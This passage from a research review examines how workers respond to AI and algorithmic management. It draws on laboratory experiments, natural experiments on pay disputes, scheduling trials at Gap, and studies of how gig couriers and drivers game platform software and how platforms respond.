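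The pay rule may explain why the hidden cost did not appear. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, an offended agent saves money by giving less, but here a worker who wanted to punish the principal lost 12 points for every slider left undone. Workers should therefore be more tempted to retaliate by working less when they earn a fixed hourly wage than when they are paid per delivery, whether their manager is a person or an AI.

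The table also needs some caution because workers in the algorithm group placed 23.6 sliders in the practice round, compared with 21.8 in the human group, before anyone had faced a minimum. That head start could account for most of the 2.1 in the top row. The human principals also chose when to apply the minimum. If they tended to spare slow workers, the workers who faced it would look faster even if it had no effect. *Strobel's* 2025 laboratory experiment, which the same review describes, points in a similar direction. Employees chose higher effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did, but they only stated an effort level and did no work.

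After the slider rounds, each worker received 100 points and could send any number of them to the principal. The experimenters tripled whatever the worker sent, and the principal could return some of it, so sending points was a sign of trust. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, although the average amount sent did not clearly fall. The paper's abstract attributes the loss of trust to human control, but the main tests found no difference between workers controlled by a person and those controlled by the algorithm. The evidence is weak because only 23 people sent nothing. If the effect is real, some workers blamed the principal for a decision the principal had no power to make, and an employer that delegates an unpopular decision to software may still be blamed for it.

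### A Minecraft workplace with four kinds of manager

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with working AI managers and a more realistic job. The job left workers more room for judgement than sliders do, and the managers evaluated them, which the Vienna algorithm did not do. The researchers built a factory in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The 382 workers had enough experience to judge their own skill, and they rated it as beginner, intermediate or advanced before they started. Each then had three 10-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe and could choose how to do it. A manager's avatar watched, and after each round the manager rated the worker on the same scale. A beginner rating earned nothing, intermediate earned 20 cents and advanced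 earned 50 cents.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four types of manager. The human managers were participants who had performed exceptionally well in training. A rule-based AI judged workers by how quickly they progressed through the steps needed for the pickaxe. A decision-tree AI, trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, rated workers using a series of branching questions. In the fourth condition, a human manager made the decision after seeing the rule-based AI's recommendation.

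| Source of rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' own ratings | 8% | 61% | 31% | (28 cents) |

The figure in brackets is what workers would have earned if their pay had been based on their own ratings. Human managers paid almost exactly that amount on average. The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, and the decision-tree AI paid about 60% less than them.

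After every round, workers rated the fairness of both the procedure and the result of their evaluation. Average ratings were practically identical under human managers and the rule-based AI, but clearly lower under the decision-tree AI. Motivation, which workers reported before each attempt, fell by 0.14 on the study's measure under the decision-tree AI and did not change significantly under the rule-based AI.

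Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between disappointment and perceived unfairness. Under a human manager, workers whose rating matched their self-rating found the evaluation fairer than those rated lower, by 0.72 in the statistical model. Those rated higher than their self-rating found it fairer still, by 1.30. Under the rule-based AI, both gaps were roughly half as large. Workers who felt fairly treated in one round were more motivated in the next, so the smaller drop in perceived fairness also limited the loss of motivation.

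The researchers suggest that people see an algorithm's decision as more objective and less intentional, and so are less likely to read disrespect into it. Reciprocity would predict the same mechanism. Results from workers whose human manager had received AI advice give this explanation some support. The ratings these workers received had moved towards the AI's, but a person delivered them, and the researchers found no sign that the link had weakened.

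Several features of the experiment make the result less dramatic than a 40% pay cut that nobody minded. One is that the rule-based AI gave the lowest rating to only 11% of workers, about half the human managers' share. It saved money by almost never giving the highest rating. So fewer people went unpaid under this AI than under a human, and workers who had rated themselves intermediate usually got the rating they expected. The decision-tree AI rated nearly half of the workers as beginners, and people reacted badly. The severity of the ratings alone could explain much of the difference in how people reacted to the two programs, although Dong and colleagues note that differences in how the programs judged people may also have mattered.

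The workers also had no obvious way of knowing about the cut, because each had only one kind of manager and they could not communicate with one another. A person earning 20 cents a round from the AI had no contact with the people earning 50 cents from a human for similar work. In a real warehouse or on a drivers' forum, workers compare pay, and grievances often start with that comparison. Without communication, the workers also could not respond collectively, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether those under the rule-based AI would have organized.

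The amounts were also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, so over three rounds the average worker earned a total of about $8.34 under the rule-based AI and about $8.67 under a human, a difference of about 4%. Losing 40% of a wage someone lives on would presumably hurt more.

The study does not rule out a loss of motivation under the rule-based AI. The best estimate was a drop of 0.07, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. That range includes the 0.14 drop that the researchers treated as real under the decision-tree AI. The evidence for equal fairness ratings is better because the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. Its confidence interval still allows a difference of a third of a point in either direction.

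### Experiments in which people resisted

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on monitoring that feeds into an evaluation. People reacted worse when an algorithm did the monitoring than when a person did. The paper gives effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

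Two of the experiments involved monitoring people while they worked. In the first, 157 students met in small groups on Zoom to think of themes for an amusement park. Some groups believed that an AI was monitoring them, while a human research assistant monitored the others. The "AI" was a Zoom account that the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group was told that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for their park. Those under the supposed AI came up with an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 under the human (*d* = 0.52). When invited to comment on the study, 31% of the AI group criticized the monitoring, but only 7% of the human group did.

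The human assistant left the room, came back and spoke, while the AI's account stayed throughout and sent text, so the two conditions differed in more than the monitor's identity. Schlund and Zitek therefore ran the experiment again with 117 people, keeping both monitors present as silent accounts that sent written messages. The AI group again produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7, *d* = 0.43) and felt less autonomous (*d* = 0.70). Criticism was much rarer this time, coming from 7 of 60 people under the AI and none under the human.

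Schlund and Zitek interpret both the complaints and the lower output as resistance, an attempt to regain a sense of control. The data support this for complaints, because people who felt less autonomous criticized the monitoring more. But how autonomous people felt did not predict how many ideas they produced. The lower output may instead have come from stress or distraction, and one student wrote that the AI had made the situation "more stressful and less creative". An employer would see the same drop in either case, but the remedy might be better treatment if people are holding back, or fewer interruptions if they can't concentrate.

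In the other two experiments, participants recalled or imagined being monitored. The 107 people who recalled being monitored by both an AI and a person reported a stronger wish to resist the AI (3.5 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.31). Another 814 imagined working in a call centre that analysed samples of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, their intention to quit was slightly higher with an algorithm than with a person (5.2 against 4.9), but the difference was not quite significant. When the purpose was to give them feedback for their own development, it was 4.3 with the algorithm and 4.6 with the person, again not a significant difference. Changing the purpose therefore lowered the intention to quit an algorithmically monitored job by about 0.9 points, three times the gap between algorithm and person under evaluation. This suggests that employers should consider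 how they use monitoring data at least as carefully as who or what collects it. However, the participants accepted the stated purpose, and real staff may doubt a promise that feedback will never affect their pay.

These experiments and the Minecraft one differ in ways that could account for the opposite results. Progress towards a pickaxe is easy to measure, and an experienced player could see why a fast round deserved a good rating. Counting ideas for an amusement park is a cruder way to judge creative work, and every group received the message that it had too few ideas, regardless of what it had produced. One student correctly complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". But the human assistant delivered the same inaccurate message and was criticized less, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. People may give a human evaluator more benefit of the doubt because they assume a person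 understands what they were trying to do.

### Loss of status

Workers can accept an AI manager's decisions and still dislike how having one makes them look to others. In the first study of *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024), 229 Americans with full-time jobs imagined an AI replacing their human boss. They expected to lose status, which the paper defines as the respect or admiration a person receives from others.

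In the next three studies, people who considered remote jobs managed mainly by algorithms expected lower status, which helped to explain why they also expected to feel worse in such jobs. They expected lower status because people tend to believe that algorithms cannot handle context or unusual cases, and so conclude that a job an algorithm can manage must be simple. They drew this conclusion about other people's jobs as well as their own.

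For the fifth study, the researchers built a working AI manager with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It instructed participants in a brainstorming task, gave them feedback and set their monetary rewards. These participants still saw themselves as having lower status than participants with human managers did. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models. If status falls because people think algorithms can manage only simple work, the effect could shrink as people see software manage complicated work, but none of the five studies could test this.

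Scheduling and productivity systems would not record this reaction. It is most likely to affect who applies for a job and who brags about having one, and by the time it shows up in recruitment figures, a manager may have no reason to connect it with the software. Language models can also earn less goodwill than human managers do for being supportive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe experiments that found an "empathy penalty": people judged identical supportive messages less empathetic when they were labeled as coming from an AI.

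### Imagined managers and actual ones

Much of the evidence that people resist AI managers comes from asking them to imagine having one. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) gives three reasons to distrust their predictions. First, people overestimate how strongly and how long they will feel something, and underestimate how well they will adapt. Second, someone who has never had an AI manager may rely on news coverage, which is mostly about harsh cases such as Amazon's warehouses. Third, a question such as "How fair would this feel after six months?" is hard, so people may instead answer an easier one, such as whether they would like to switch now. They often prefer what they already have, which biases that answer against the AI.

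Studies of workers who already have an AI manager avoid these problems, and they often find more favourable attitudes. But they can make reactions look too positive. People who disliked the system most may have left or never applied, and workers with insecure jobs may say they are satisfied because they suspect that their employer will see their answers. These studies also usually lack a comparable group under human management.

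To avoid both sets of problems, the researchers ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where clients pay people for small tasks. Among the 504 participants, performance, intrinsic motivation, perceived fairness and commitment did not differ significantly between AI and human management. Yet del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that respondents to a representative survey of 488 people in the UK, conducted for the same paper, strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The survey and the experiment involved different people, so the contrast does not prove that experience changed anyone's attitude. It does show that an employer could be very wrong if it used a general opinion poll to predict how workers would perform.

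A non-significant result also does not rule out a modest effect. If half of the participants worked under each kind of manager, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one. It would probably have detected effects as large as those on idea generation in Schlund and Zitek's Zoom experiments. The setting also matters, because workers on Mechanical Turk are used to anonymous clients and have no long-term relationship with any of them. They lose little when a program replaces the client, while a nurse or shop assistant who has worked for the same supervisor for years would lose more.

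Forecasting errors cannot explain the Zoom results, because those students were reacting to monitoring as it happened. However, the AI was only a pretend one. Dong and colleagues argue in the Minecraft paper that such studies measure responses to the idea of AI, which people can find more unpleasant than real AI. That may be part of the explanation, though a real AI manager, GPT-3, still lowered people's sense of status. Real experience can also favour the algorithm outright, as it did in a field experiment with warehouse pickers at Alibaba.

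### When nobody objects

The Minecraft workplace experiment gives the clearest reason not to generalize about how people react to "AI management". Two AI managers supervised the same task, with the same pay scale and workers from the same pool, but only one of them damaged perceived fairness and motivation. An employer that tested the rule-based program and then bought the decision-tree one would have misjudged how its staff would react. Whether people react well or badly depends on how the particular system rates them, what the ratings are used for and whether the ratings make sense to them.

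The absence of a reaction is even easier to misread. Human managers gave the top rating to 46% of their workers, while the rule-based AI gave it to 1%. Workers were assigned to managers at random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled, and the two sets of ratings can't both have been accurate. Yet workers considered them equally fair on average, so perceived fairness doesn't show which manager was right. The experiment had no independent measure of what each worker deserved, so the human managers may have been too generous, or the AI too harsh.

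This creates a problem for any optimizer that takes reactions into account. If a company's software had learned from the Minecraft data how motivation responds to each manager, it would recommend the rule-based AI, because the wage bill falls by 40% and motivation hardly changes. Managers have traditionally had a practical reason to avoid unjustified pay cuts, because workers might resent them and work less. That reason disappears if a program can make such cuts without causing resentment. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend auditing AI managers for their capacity to bypass such reactions, as well as for efficiency and accuracy. The audit would have to compare pay and ratings across managers, which none of the workers in the experiment could do.

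## Field and natural experiments on pay, schedules and task assignment

In the Minecraft experiment, workers accepted lower pay from a rule-based program and showed little sign of losing motivation. Employees reacted more sharply in three natural experiments, which measured the damage after human bosses cut their pay or won a pay dispute against them.

### Faulty tyres from a plant in dispute

In January 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone asked its American union to accept 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, 30% lower pay for new hires and several other concessions. The contract expired in April. In July, 4,200 workers went on strike, and the company quickly hired replacements. In May 1995 the union offered to return to work unconditionally, but the company kept the replacements and took strikers back only gradually, so the dispute lasted until December 1996. In August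 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres. Most of the failures involved the tread suddenly coming off, and US regulators linked the tyres under investigation to 271 deaths.

Almost all the tyres of the main recalled size came from three plants. The plant in Decatur, Illinois, was in the dispute. The North Carolina plant had no union, and the Quebec plant had a shorter strike without replacement workers. Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, counted the compensation claims against tyres from each plant by year of manufacture. Four years after production, Decatur tyres from 1994 to 1996 were at least 15 times more likely to have led to a claim than tyres from the other plants. Some of that gap may reflect lasting differences between the plants, so Krueger and Mas also made a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which measures how much more an affected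 group changed than an unaffected group over the same period. By that measure, and allowing for the number and age of the tyres, claims against Decatur tyres were about 4.4 times as high as they would have been without the dispute.

Claims depend partly on where and how people drive, so Krueger and Mas also looked at laboratory tests in which Firestone ran tyres at increasing speed until they burst. Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute failed about 17 miles earlier than expected from the comparison with other plants and years. They still met the standard for their speed rating, so the company had no reason to reject them based on this test.

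The inexperience of replacement workers doesn't explain when the bad tyres were made. Tyres made in early 1995, when replacements did much of the work, drew fairly few complaints. Complaints were high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, when union members were still at work and the company was demanding concessions. They were higher still for tyres made between late 1995 and mid-1996, when returning strikers worked alongside people who had taken their jobs. Krueger and Mas suspect friction between the two groups, though laxer inspection could also have let more bad tyres out of the plant. They call their evidence circumstantial and warn against generalizing from one firm, whose records became public only because the tyres failed.

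They estimate that the extra defects killed more than 40 people. Failures were most common in tyres about five years old, so an optimizer that judged the company's 1994 pay policy by its costs through 1995 would have counted the lower wages but missed nearly all of the claims.

### Arrests after a lost pay claim

New Jersey barred its police from striking. When a town and its police union could not agree on a raise, each submitted an offer, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) compared police work in the 12 months before and after 383 of these rulings between 1978 and 1995. Towns where the police won and towns where they lost had similar crime and arrest figures beforehand, so the ruling is the most likely cause of any later difference between them.

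Police "clear" a crime when they solve it by arresting someone. After the rulings, the gap in monthly clearances between towns where police won and towns where they lost widened by about 16 per 100,000 residents, or 12%. The widening took around four months to show clearly and lasted about a year. The gap widened for assaults, robberies and burglaries, but not for murders and rapes. Reported crime also rose by 5.5% in towns where police lost, although this estimate is much less certain. Because every case ended in a win for one side, Mas can't tell how much of the 12% came from losing police doing less and how much from winning police doing more.

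The officers who lost in arbitration still got a raise. On average, towns offered 6.1% and unions asked for 7.7%, and this difference of about 1.5 percentage points led to a 12% difference in crimes solved. Performance fell more where the award was further below the union's demand. Payroll data would show that all of these officers had a higher wage than under the old contract. To forecast their reaction, an employer would also need to know what they had expected.

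### Refunds after a pay cut

Pay-setting software could easily recommend raising a threshold in a commission table. A large US retailer did this in 2014, when its shops were in financial difficulty. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020), in *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, followed 434 sales staff in the retailer's call centres from two months before the change to four months after it. They earned an hourly wage plus commission, at a rate that depended partly on the share of their calls that ended in a sale. The retailer raised the two cut-offs for that share from 27% to 30% and from 37% to 40%, which would have cut commission by 13% if performance had stayed the same. The comparison group was 531 customer-service workers in the same call centres, whose pay was almost entirely fixed and did not change.

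The sales staff handled as many calls and sold as much as before, but customers returned more of what they bought, raising refunds from roughly 9% of sales to 15%. Refunds began rising in the first two weeks and stayed above normal until the data ended. More of the staff also quit.

Coviello and colleagues argue that this was more than ordinary slacking, because the company paid commission on sales minus refunds. A worker who only wanted to put in less effort would have done better to sell less than to sell parts that customers would return. The extra refunds cost the staff about 15% of their commission, slightly more than the pay cut. Managers believed that staff were selling the wrong parts as a protest. The pattern supports that view, but Coviello and colleagues say they have no conclusive proof of motive.

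Newer staff quit in much greater numbers and their refunds rose sharply, while long-serving staff did not quit more and their refunds rose only slightly. Workers who had not generated high refunds at first were more likely to do so later if many of their teammates had, as threshold models would predict. Quitting showed no such pattern. The usual call-centre measures would not have alerted a manager to any of this, because the number of calls, time per call, gross sales and customer satisfaction changed little or not at all.

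Workers at another sales call centre reacted almost the opposite way. According to *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes*, a compensation change there cut take-home pay by 7% for the average affected worker. Those who stayed hardly changed how they worked, but the most productive staff quit at a much higher rate. A model trained on data from either firm would have wrongly predicted how workers at the other would react.

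### Steadier schedules at Gap

A randomized trial at the clothing chain Gap is the strongest evidence on what unstable schedules cost an employer. It ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports that before the trial, headquarters gave each store a weekly budget of hours based on a sales forecast, and software divided the hours among staff based on their stated availability. Shifts changed from day to day and week to week. Managers could edit them, but if a store went over its hours, an email to the whole district highlighted the store in red.

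In 19 of the stores, managers agreed to make schedules steadier. They set standard start and end times, tried to give people the same shifts each week and offered a core group a loose guarantee of 20 hours. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen of these stores also received extra staff hours when the researchers judged they were losing sales. The software kept producing schedules as before, and managers usually had to override all or part of them to carry out the new policy, so the trial partly compared managers' scheduling with the software's.

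The stores with steadier schedules did better, but estimates of the gain have changed. The 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7%. In the journal version, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) found that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, raising sales per hour of labour by 5.1%, or about two years of normal productivity growth in retail. These later figures are better to use because they cover every store assigned to the programme, including those that carried out little of it. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* (2022) mentions a gain of 16.4% from models that adjust for how far stores complied, but that figure depends on further assumptions.

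The programme changed schedules much less than that result might suggest. At its peak, a shift in the treated stores had a 66% chance of falling at an employee's usual time of day, compared with 62% in the other stores. Over the whole trial, 41% of shifts under the programme started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time, compared with 46% without it. Gap had also just abolished on-call shifts and introduced two weeks' notice of schedules in all its US stores. Since the comparison stores had these improvements too, the trial can't measure the effect of on-call shifts.

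The extra staffing could account for a fair part of this large gain from a modest change. Gap spent about $31,200 on it. If those hours cost $10 each and brought in the average $125 of sales, they would have added about $390,000. Hours added at short-staffed times may have brought in more than that average. The whole programme added $2.9 million in sales by the 2018 report's estimate, which would fall to roughly $1.4 million at the later estimate. The researchers also assigned only 25 of the 28 stores at random. The other three had helped to develop the programme and stayed in the treated group.

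The rest of the gain probably came from better work on the shop floor. Sales rose because a larger share of visitors bought something and customers spent more, so the increase did not require more visitors. One manager explained that an employee who worked every Tuesday knew which signs to put up for the Tuesday promotion. Regular hours also made it easier for employees to catch the right bus, and fewer of them arrived late.

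Williams and colleagues found that employees' schedules were about an hour a week shorter under the programme, although Equitable Growth says that the labour savings did not come from cuts in scheduled hours. About half of the part-timers Williams and colleagues surveyed wanted more work, and for these employees a steadier rota could also mean lower pay.

### Late changes and quitting

A study of restaurants isolates one kind of disruption, unlike the Gap trial, which changed several things at once. Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Call to Duty*, analyzed about 1.4 million transactions handled by servers at 25 restaurants in a US chain. They distinguished shifts that servers learned about at short notice, usually two days ahead, from changes that managers made on the day itself. When managers asked servers to stay past the end of a shift, the bills of the parties they served fell by 4.4%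 on average, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021). The servers were putting less effort into suggesting additional menu items.

Managers did not make these requests at random. They presumably ask servers to stay when the restaurant is unusually busy, and servers are tired at the end of a shift, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for these differences.

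Even if its software counted the lost sales correctly, a restaurant might still rationally keep asking people to stay late. On a $60 bill, 4.4% is $2.64. If the restaurant keeps 60 cents of each dollar after paying for ingredients, it loses about $16 in profit on ten such bills. Paying a spare server $15 an hour to stand by all evening would cost more.

Williams and colleagues describe research by Kesavan and Kuhnen (2017) in a department store chain, where unstable schedules led to higher turnover, including among highly productive employees. Turnover may have cost the chain as much as 20% of its payroll. A scheduling program that cut paid hours there by a few per cent could easily lose money through turnover if it made schedules much less stable.

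At Gap, however, steadier schedules did not change overall turnover. The two findings are compatible because hours at Gap remained very unstable. The standard deviation of an employee's weekly hours was typically about 71% of their average, and the programme reduced this variation by only 4% for someone with average length of service. Few people would change their minds about quitting over such a small difference. The trial may also have been too short to show an effect.

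The programme did seem to change who left. Employees who quit treated stores had on average worked there 10.8 months less than those who would have quit without it, which suggests the programme helped keep experienced staff. If total departures really stayed the same, newer staff must have quit more often. A scheduler whose objective counted turnover as a single rate would therefore have measured no benefit, even though the stores were keeping the people who were probably best at selling.

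### What a count of labour hours leaves out

Williams and colleagues describe several costs of unstable schedules that a program minimizing paid hours would leave out.

| Cost | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Managers' time | A weekly schedule that had taken three to four hours to write took an hour and a half once shifts were steadier. At one large store, the time fell from three days to four hours. |
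| Training | Managers usually had 8 to 12 paid hours to train each new hire and thought this was too few. New hires marked down the wrong goods and left security tags on purchases. |
| Misplaced stock | In a separate department store study, 35% of items left in fitting rooms became "phantom stockouts", where staff tell customers that something is sold out although it is in the store. |
| Limited availability | 49% of Gap's part-time staff had a second job, so some could not stay late or take an extra shift. |

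The last of these problems can make itself worse. Short, uncertain hours push people into second jobs, which limit when they can work at the store. The store then has to spread its hours over more people, so each gets fewer. Workers' stated availability, like the absence rate in the supermarket example, is therefore partly a result of past schedules.

Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at Gap, less than the software's design implied. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and executives' visits after schedules had gone out. One manager had to add 100 to 150 hours for a visit with four days' notice, and another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place. Headquarters could have prevented both problems by settling its plans earlier, but better forecasts of customer traffic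 would not have helped. A store's scheduling program cannot optimize when headquarters makes its plans.

### Algorithms that hand out tasks

Employees can also welcome an algorithm, at least when the alternative is a manager who might have favourites. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes a 2019 experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues with 50 pickers in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Pickers collect goods from the shelves, usually working from lists of about 20 items. Half of them received each list from a manager, who appeared to have some say in it. The others scanned a barcode and received the list on a handheld device. In fact, an algorithm made the lists for both groups, and the researchers made sure the lists were equally difficult.

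Over two weeks and nearly 4,500 lists, the warehouse pickers who received their lists by barcode were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after adjustment for workload, time of day and workers' characteristics. Everyone earned an hourly wage, so they had no obvious financial reason to work faster. They considered the assignment process fairer, and those who cared most about fairness at work sped up the most. A second, similar field experiment produced comparable results, and American participants who imagined themselves in the warehouse also considered assignment by algorithm fairer.

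The same algorithm produced both groups' lists, so the difference must come from how people received the lists and what they believed about them, not from better assignments. The algorithm also did less to these workers than the supposed AI did in Schlund and Zitek's experiments, because it assigned the pickers items to collect but did not criticize them.

No group in the experiment worked the way the warehouse normally did, with pickers taking printed lists from a pile on a table. The barcode may have made people faster, or a manager handing out lists may have made them slower. If the manager slowed them down, a warehouse that replaced its pile of paper with barcodes would gain nothing. The groups were also small, with 25 people in each, so a single picker who was 50% faster than the others would raise the group's average by 2%.

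In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, Kyung tested the effect of letting delivery riders choose their orders, in a randomized experiment with one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions. The participants worked for a food delivery app with 60% of its market. One group had to take the orders an algorithm assigned, another chose from a list an AI recommended, and a third worked without the algorithm.

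Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those with assigned orders but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more capable and more autonomous than the other two groups. Kyung's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much slower a platform's deliveries would be. A dispatch program that minimizes delivery time would not offer the list. Kyung suggests that the platform could benefit too, though probably only if riders who feel more autonomous stay longer or work better. Union members may value autonomy more than other riders do.

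### What field trials miss

A trial's length determines which reactions it can detect. Refunds at the call centre rose within two weeks of the pay cut, but the difference in police clearances took about four months to show clearly, and most of the tyre failures came years later. A two-week experiment like the one at Alibaba would have detected only the refunds. Short trials can also exaggerate temporary problems. Many Gap managers worried about publishing schedules two weeks ahead, but most adapted quickly.

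People may also work faster for a while because a device is new or because researchers are watching. Both groups at Alibaba had a new procedure, which reduces this problem, but the scanner may have interested workers more than a manager with a list did. Two weeks of data can't show whether the difference would last.

Trials can also mislead when treating one group affects the other. Suppose that a district has 100 riders and 300 orders an evening. Sixty orders pay $8 and the rest pay $5. If an algorithm assigns the orders evenly, each rider delivers three and earns $16.80 on average. In a trial, ten riders are allowed to choose their orders. Each takes three $8 orders and earns $24, which leaves the other 90 riders with an average of $16. The measured gain from choice is $8 an evening. But if all 100 riders could choose, they would share the same orders and still earn $16.80 on average, so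 the real gain would be zero. Choice can produce savings, for example if riders pick orders that lie on their way, and Kyung's measure of profit for distance travelled may reflect some of these. A platform would still be unwise to expect the gain measured in a trial once everyone had a choice.

Comparisons between workers can also distort a trial. Coviello and colleagues cite studies by Breza and colleagues (2018) and Dube and colleagues (2019), which found that a raise for co-workers increases absence and quitting among people whose own pay stays the same. If an employer gave better shifts to half of a store's staff, the other half might resent this and work less, and the trial would overstate the benefit of the better shifts. If the other half instead worked harder in the hope of getting better shifts too, the trial would understate the benefit.

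Gap avoided most of this by giving whole stores the same treatment. Its treated stores also sold more to the visitors they already had, so they probably weren't just taking customers from the others. But assigning treatment by store reduces the effective sample size. More than 2,300 people worked in the 28 stores during the trial, but people in the same store share a manager, a location and a customer base, so a trial of a store-wide policy has closer to 28 independent observations than 2,300.

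Employers also decide what researchers may test. Gap agreed to try better schedules, but few companies would let researchers impose worse ones at random, so evidence on harsh treatment comes mostly from natural experiments such as the tyre dispute. Even if an employer agreed to test worse shifts in a few stores, the results would mainly show the effects on lateness, sales and quitting in those stores. Researchers would learn little about the chance of a chain-wide strike, because employees elsewhere would have no new grievance of their own.

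## Interviews, surveys and protest records from gig platforms

A trial in a few shops provides little evidence about collective protest, but drivers and couriers on gig platforms have protested often enough for researchers to study it directly. Researchers have interviewed workers and managers, surveyed couriers and counted protests reported in the news.

### Surge log-offs and other tactics

Drivers cannot see how the dispatch and pay software works, so they begin by guessing. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017) used forum data and interviews with Uber drivers, and found that drivers regained some autonomy by "guessing, resisting, switching, and gaming" the system. A University of Warwick release about the research described one form of gaming, the mass switch-off. Drivers in one area log off together, the app registers a shortage of cars, and surge pricing raises the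 fare.

Suppose 20 drivers are waiting near a station and 12 passengers are about to request rides. Each ride pays the driver $12, and the app raises fares by half whenever requests outnumber free cars. If all the drivers stay online, they earn $144 between them. If 10 log off, only 10 cars remain for 12 requests, and each ride pays $18. The missing drivers then log back on, and the group earns $216, provided the higher fare lasts long enough and no passenger gives up.

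The trick works because the app counts only the drivers who are online, even if others are nearby. A log-off is also easy to mistake for a success of surge pricing, which is meant to bring drivers out, because the data contain a higher fare followed by more cars. The drivers face the same free-rider problem as #DeclineNow, since anyone who stays online can take a surge fare without missing a ride.

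A single driver can't create a shortage, but some try to influence the software on their own. The researcher Emma McDaid found that some Uber drivers tried to confuse the algorithm by going offline and coming back at varying times, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*.

Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic management and worker agency* that food couriers also raise fees by logging off, or by staying online and refusing orders. The platform managers they interviewed described other tactics. Some couriers fake their GPS position or run several accounts. At one platform, couriers posed as customers, ordered food from a cooperating restaurant, and cancelled once they had collected it. The platform was legally bound to pay for food the restaurant had already prepared, and the restaurant gave the courier a share.

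Workers have less room to experiment with ratings than with surge pricing. A wrong guess about surge pricing may waste ten minutes, but couriers with poor rankings at Deliveroo and Foodora lost access to the best shifts, according to earlier research that Dasgupta and colleagues review. They also cite Rahman's 2021 study of opaque evaluations, *The Invisible Cage*, on workers who complain about the system but don't try to influence it. These workers often depend on the platform for their income and fear sanctions. The reactions of workers with the most to lose from a bad rating system may therefore be the hardest to detect.

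Couriers compare their guesses in forums and chat groups, and a tactic that one courier found by accident can spread through a city. Wider use makes the tactic more powerful but also easier to detect. Managers sometimes noticed a tactic only when couriers across a market were using it and the platform's performance figures changed.

### What platforms do about it

Dasgupta and colleagues held 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for a total of ten food and grocery platforms. The managers usually learn of a tactic from odd data, such as an implausible number of deliveries in a short time or a payment that nobody can explain. Discovery often depends on luck and can take a week or two. Even when workers strike, the managers may not know why. One manager said that if couriers withdrew without notice, the company might assume that a competitor was paying more.

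Managers then decide whether they are dealing with gaming, fraud or industrial action, and whether it is worth stopping. One recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud but ignored it because the business was growing. Platforms have since set up fraud teams, but a manager who had done fraud work described constant friction with the heads of national operations, who had growth targets.

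| What couriers did | What platforms did |
|---|---|
| Refused orders or logged off to raise fees | Capped the fee for an order |
| Faked their GPS position | Released new versions of the app and planned QR codes for couriers to scan at restaurants |
| Rented, swapped or duplicated accounts | Required face recognition at regular intervals |
| Marked food as delivered when it wasn't | Required a two-digit code from the customer |

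The two-digit code cut false deliveries at one platform to a tenth of their earlier rate. It also slows honest couriers, who have to get the code and enter it at the door.

The fee cap restrains couriers who hold out for a good price as well as groups that fake a shortage. One platform set the cap at £45 and, if couriers refused an order for more than 15 minutes, told the customer that no riders were available. The mathematical model of #DeclineNow assumed that a platform would never change its pay rule in response to refusals, but this one did. A platform can also learn from refusals. If every courier turns down a £6 delivery on a wet night, £6 is probably too little. A fee that rises until somebody accepts is a crude auction, and bidders in auctions normally hold out for a good price. The managers used the word "gaming" for this as well as for faking a shortage.

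Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers who exploit loopholes end up testing the software for free. The platform uses their behavior to find and close the loopholes in the next version, and the tighter rules then also apply to couriers who never exploited any. A manager described building machine-learning models to block couriers' strategies and then seeing couriers invent new ones.

This account may exaggerate how far couriers lose ground. Managers can describe only the tactics they have noticed, and a tactic that produces no unusual data could keep working for years. They also have an interest in presenting the company as in control. Ten of the 17 had their current or most recent platform job at the same company, so the findings depend heavily on that company's history.

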